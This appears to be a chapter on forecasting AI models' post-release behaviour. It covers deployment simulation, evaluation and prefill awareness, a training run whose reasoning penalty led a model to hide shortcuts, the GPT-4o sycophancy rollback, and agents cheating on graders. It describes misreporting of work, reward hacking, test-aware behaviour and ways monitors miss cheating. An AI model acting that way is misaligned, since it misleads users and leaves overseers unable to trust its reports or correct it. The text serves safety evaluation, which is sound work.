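In July 2026, OpenAI researchers published an unusually direct test of whether checks before release predict behavior afterward. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take real conversations with the model now in use, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
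2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

This is a work sample, which a person who might become a template cannot provide. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment, and others were dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded every answer, so it may have shared some of the candidates' blind spots.

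The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 answers. GPT-5.2 was the previous model in the study.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
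| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for invented tool results was very good. From it, OpenAI would have known in advance that this behavior was about to triple. The forecast for the last row, which the researchers call calculator hacking, was 21 times too low.

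The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which cover only forbidden content and use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the older tests did so in 7 (54%). Across all kinds of misbehavior, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

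Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods disagreed on only five, three of which concerned extremist content. No model had failed the older test for extremism, so that test could not predict any change. Nine of the 13 cases came from releases that the researchers studied in retrospect.

Overall, the simulation did not beat a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to the many rates that barely changed. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This counts in the method's favor, because developers most need a forecast when rates are about to change, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

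The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they saw the outcomes, which is much better than explaining the results afterward. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI could not have used these final predictions to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The March predictions did not clearly beat either the older tests or the assumption of no change.

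The method can also reveal misbehavior that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated answers would have exposed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. They estimate that the search would have caught any that occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000. If copies perform 10 million tasks a day, as in the earlier example, misbehavior just below that rate could still happen nearly 300 times a day.

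Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks

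Across 60 forecasts covering three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The best integrity tests reach about 0.40, but the two correlations measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that developers can predict a model's conduct far better than employers can predict a person's.

The 0.91 mostly compares kinds of misbehavior, whereas a validity coefficient compares people. It is high largely because some kinds, such as inventing facts, are always much more common than others, such as praising extremists. A shop manager could predict that next year's staff will come in late more often than they steal from the till, and steal more often than they set fire to the building. Those predictions would correlate almost perfectly with what happened, but they would not help the manager choose between two applicants.

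Across GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the published rates at about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87, so the correlation depends little on the simulation.

To calculate a real validity coefficient for checkpoints, a developer would have to score perhaps 100 of them, release them all, and record how each one behaved. Nobody has done this, and releasing the ones that scored badly would be reckless.

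The forecasts of direction are closer to what a developer needs, because each compares two checkpoints on the same behavior. Including small changes, there were 27 such forecasts for forbidden content. The simulation got 20 right (74%), and the older tests got 16 (59%). The simulation's result is close to the typical AUC of violence-risk tools, 0.72. This comparison is loose, since the 27 cases involve only four closely related models, but it suggests that the simulation is useful but fallible, much like the better methods for people.

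### What tests of the model alone leave out

Some researchers argue that no test of a model by itself can establish how it will behave in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behavior of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

Here M is the model's weights. S is the software around the model, such as its instructions, memory and tools. C is the setting, including who uses the system and who supervises it. If S and C can vary, knowing M is not enough to determine B.

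One example is a hospital that asks about a drug interaction. One system returns the model's first answer. Another uses the same model but makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. The second system is safer, but no one could distinguish the two by testing the weights, which are identical.

Researchers examined 16 well-known tests of alignment, none of which measured whether an answer helps the user check it. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, they gave three leading models the same instructions to help users verify answers. One model's score rose to the top of the scale, while another's did not change. A developer therefore cannot assume a safeguard that worked with the old checkpoint will work with the new one.

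The argument is sound, but it applies to people too. A payroll clerk's conduct depends on whether someone else has to sign, but nobody concludes that her character is irrelevant. A developer can still learn a lot from seeing a model stay honest under many different instructions. A test result applies to the combination of model, software and setting that was tested, so the developer should test again when any of them changes.

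Williams and colleagues traced most of OpenAI's largest error, the missed calculator hacking, to differences between their simulation and the live product. The same weights behaved differently because the surrounding software differed slightly. The researchers estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

This is harder to achieve for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task and change files as they go. Running an untested model on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When that model had access to the original session, the right version of the code and records of past tool use, a judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. But the simulation still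 used the tools and permissions from the past sessions. A checkpoint that gets new tools or permissions on release will face situations that no past session contains, so premise 3, that the disposition holds in the conditions the copies will face, remains unproven for those situations.

### Evaluation awareness

Models are very good at recognizing conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also checked the reasoning it wrote while working for signs that it had thought about being tested.

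| Measure | Older tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 identifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Its reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The last two rows cover only alignment tests, such as staged temptations. The top row shows what the model can work out when asked, not what it thinks about during a task. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. But a model that did behave worse would pass nearly all the older tests and could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations.

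Human applicants always know that they are being tested, but studies that followed them afterward found that integrity tests have some validity despite faking. A test can therefore still be useful when a model knows it is being evaluated, if someone has compared the test's results with later conduct. Few tests of models have been checked this way, and the older tests in the OpenAI study did not do well when they were.

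*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason to expect models to behave differently in tests than at work. If a model can tell safety training from training to finish tasks, it can learn to follow safety rules only in the former. It might explain the rules perfectly when asked and ignore them in the middle of a job. This is an argument from incentives, so it doesn't show how often real models learn to do this.

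Simulated conversations largely avoid the problem, with rates on all three measures within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to do something terrible. A developer who wants to see how a checkpoint handles a serious temptation usually has to invent one, and models recognize invented temptations more easily than any other kind of test.

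### Prefill awareness

Evaluators sometimes write part of a model's answer for it, or insert an earlier message that it never wrote, and then watch how it continues. For example, they may make it appear that the model has already begun misconduct, to see whether it will stop. The result may be misleading if the model can tell that it did not write those words. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability.

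The researchers began with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept only questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written everything attributed to it, it detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own words. When asked in the most effective way, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

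Noticing an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. Opus 4.5 often went back to its original preference without reporting that anything was wrong, including in 28% of cases in one version of the experiment. An evaluator who only asked the model whether it had noticed an insertion would have missed these cases.

In transcripts where the inserted messages described serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 said 88% of the time that it had not written them. If a model declines to continue misconduct because it thinks someone else wrote it, a developer might wrongly conclude that the model rejects misconduct in general. But the researchers had no examples of such misconduct that Opus 4.5 had really written to compare with, so it may simply have disowned anything bad. In coding tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work that had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly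 everything, including most of its own successes. Some detections also depended on stray formatting that the testing software had left in the messages. Prefill awareness is therefore real, but how much of it researchers find varies a great deal with the test.

Deployment simulation also has a new model continue conversations that an older one began. OpenAI's figures on evaluation awareness don't cover this situation, because they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. However, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at fairly similar rates whether it continued its own conversations or GPT-5.2's, so any awareness of the difference probably did not change its behavior much.

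### How a penalty spoiled an indicator

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about what they are doing. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught cheating on coding tasks much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. A developer who sees bad intentions in the reasoning may be tempted to train them away, and Google discovered by accident what effects this can have.

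*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

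Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 888 and staying silent about 112, and that the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features of its solutions. By the end, it would have taken 1,260, mentioning about 801 and staying silent about the other 459. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% improvement, although cheating had risen by a quarter and silent cheating had quadrupled.

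In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The original penalty therefore probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

An employer could make the same mistake by asking staff each month whether they had felt tempted to steal and firing everyone who said yes. Within a year nobody would report any temptation, and the survey would be useless. The staff would know they were hiding something, but training can produce the same result without any plan on the model's part, by reinforcing whatever scores better.

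A model's reasoning may become misleading even if training doesn't directly target it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that trained openly available models with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, like the one used for InstructGPT. With this penalty, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

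Penalties for misconduct itself can also go wrong, for the reason Baum gives. Suppose a model earns 1 point for completing a task. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time and a forbidden shortcut 90% of the time, but the model loses 2 points if the monitor catches the shortcut. If the monitor catches 20% of shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average and honest work earns 0.4, so training favors the shortcut. If the monitor catches 30%, a shortcut earns only 0.3 and training favors honest work. But 30% is an average across kinds of shortcut, and a kind that the monitor catches only 10% of the time still earns 0.7. Improving the monitor may therefore change which shortcuts the model takes without making it honest.

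A developer can limit the damage by keeping some checks completely separate from training. This takes discipline, because a checkpoint that fails a check usually goes back for more training. If the developer repeats this until a version passes, it has indirectly trained against the check.

### The sycophancy release

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The service had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the update supported delusions.

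OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update generally did well on fixed tests, especially those of behavior, and that the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it required before a release measured it.

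OpenAI also had experienced staff spend time talking to the model. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the favorable numbers more weight than the staff's unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

Research on vetting people generally favors fixed rules over impressions, so OpenAI's decision to release an update that felt slightly off was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. But a fixed procedure can beat free judgment only on what it measures, and this one didn't measure the trait that mattered. Still, the case is famous because the release went wrong, so to know how much weight such unease deserves, OpenAI would also need to count the updates that felt slightly off and turned out fine.

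Another reason the user trial was weak evidence is that OpenAI judged it by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down user ratings it had added to the rewards in training. An update that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial.

OpenAI thinks the problem arose because several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A developer therefore has to test the finished checkpoint, even after testing each change separately.

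OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, monitored it over the weekend, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm without altering the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterward, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

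### Monitoring and rollback

A developer can replace every copy of a model with an earlier checkpoint whose record it already knows. Human employment has no equivalent, because an agency can revoke an officer's clearance but can't return him to who he was before he began selling secrets. OpenAI finished such a rollback about five days after the release began, while an agency that learns of an officer's arrest through continuous vetting still has to investigate and decide about one person.

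This makes premise 4, that the remaining error is tolerable when multiplied, easier to satisfy. A bad release that lasts five days instead of a year does roughly a seventieth of the harm if the harm builds up steadily and someone notices it, though neither condition is guaranteed.

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy quickly because it was visible to users in a huge number of conversations. Misconduct that users can't see produces no complaints. Suppose copies perform 10 million tasks a day, and one in 10 million goes badly wrong without anyone noticing at the time. If the developer monitors a random 1% of the tasks, its sample will include such a case about once every 100 days, and the developer must still recognize the problem.

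Outsiders sometimes notice a model's misbehavior before its developer does. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had been using a public website to cheat on a task. The agents' activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because the company stepped in. The response was fast, but it depended on someone finding 18,000 posts on an obscure site.

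Agents can also act much faster than people can respond. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes a trial in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures with instructions not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and its method spread within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. The reports are encouraging because they suggest that agents can help monitor one another even when some misbehave. But a developer that takes a weekend to recognize a problem would need an automatic way to stop agents like these.

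Rollback also can't undo harm already done, such as a leaked secret or a payment to a thief. And it works only if the earlier checkpoint is safe. Rolling back removes just what the update added, and the earlier version passed many of the same tests, so it may have the same flaw in a milder form.

A developer can reduce these risks by releasing a checkpoint gradually. Suppose it sends 1% of the 10 million daily tasks to the new version for a week, or 700,000 tasks. A defect that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about 70 times, often enough to notice, and would do a hundredth of the harm it would do in a week of full release. But a defect that occurs once in 10 million tasks would have only a 7% chance of appearing during that week, even though it would occur about once a day after the full release.
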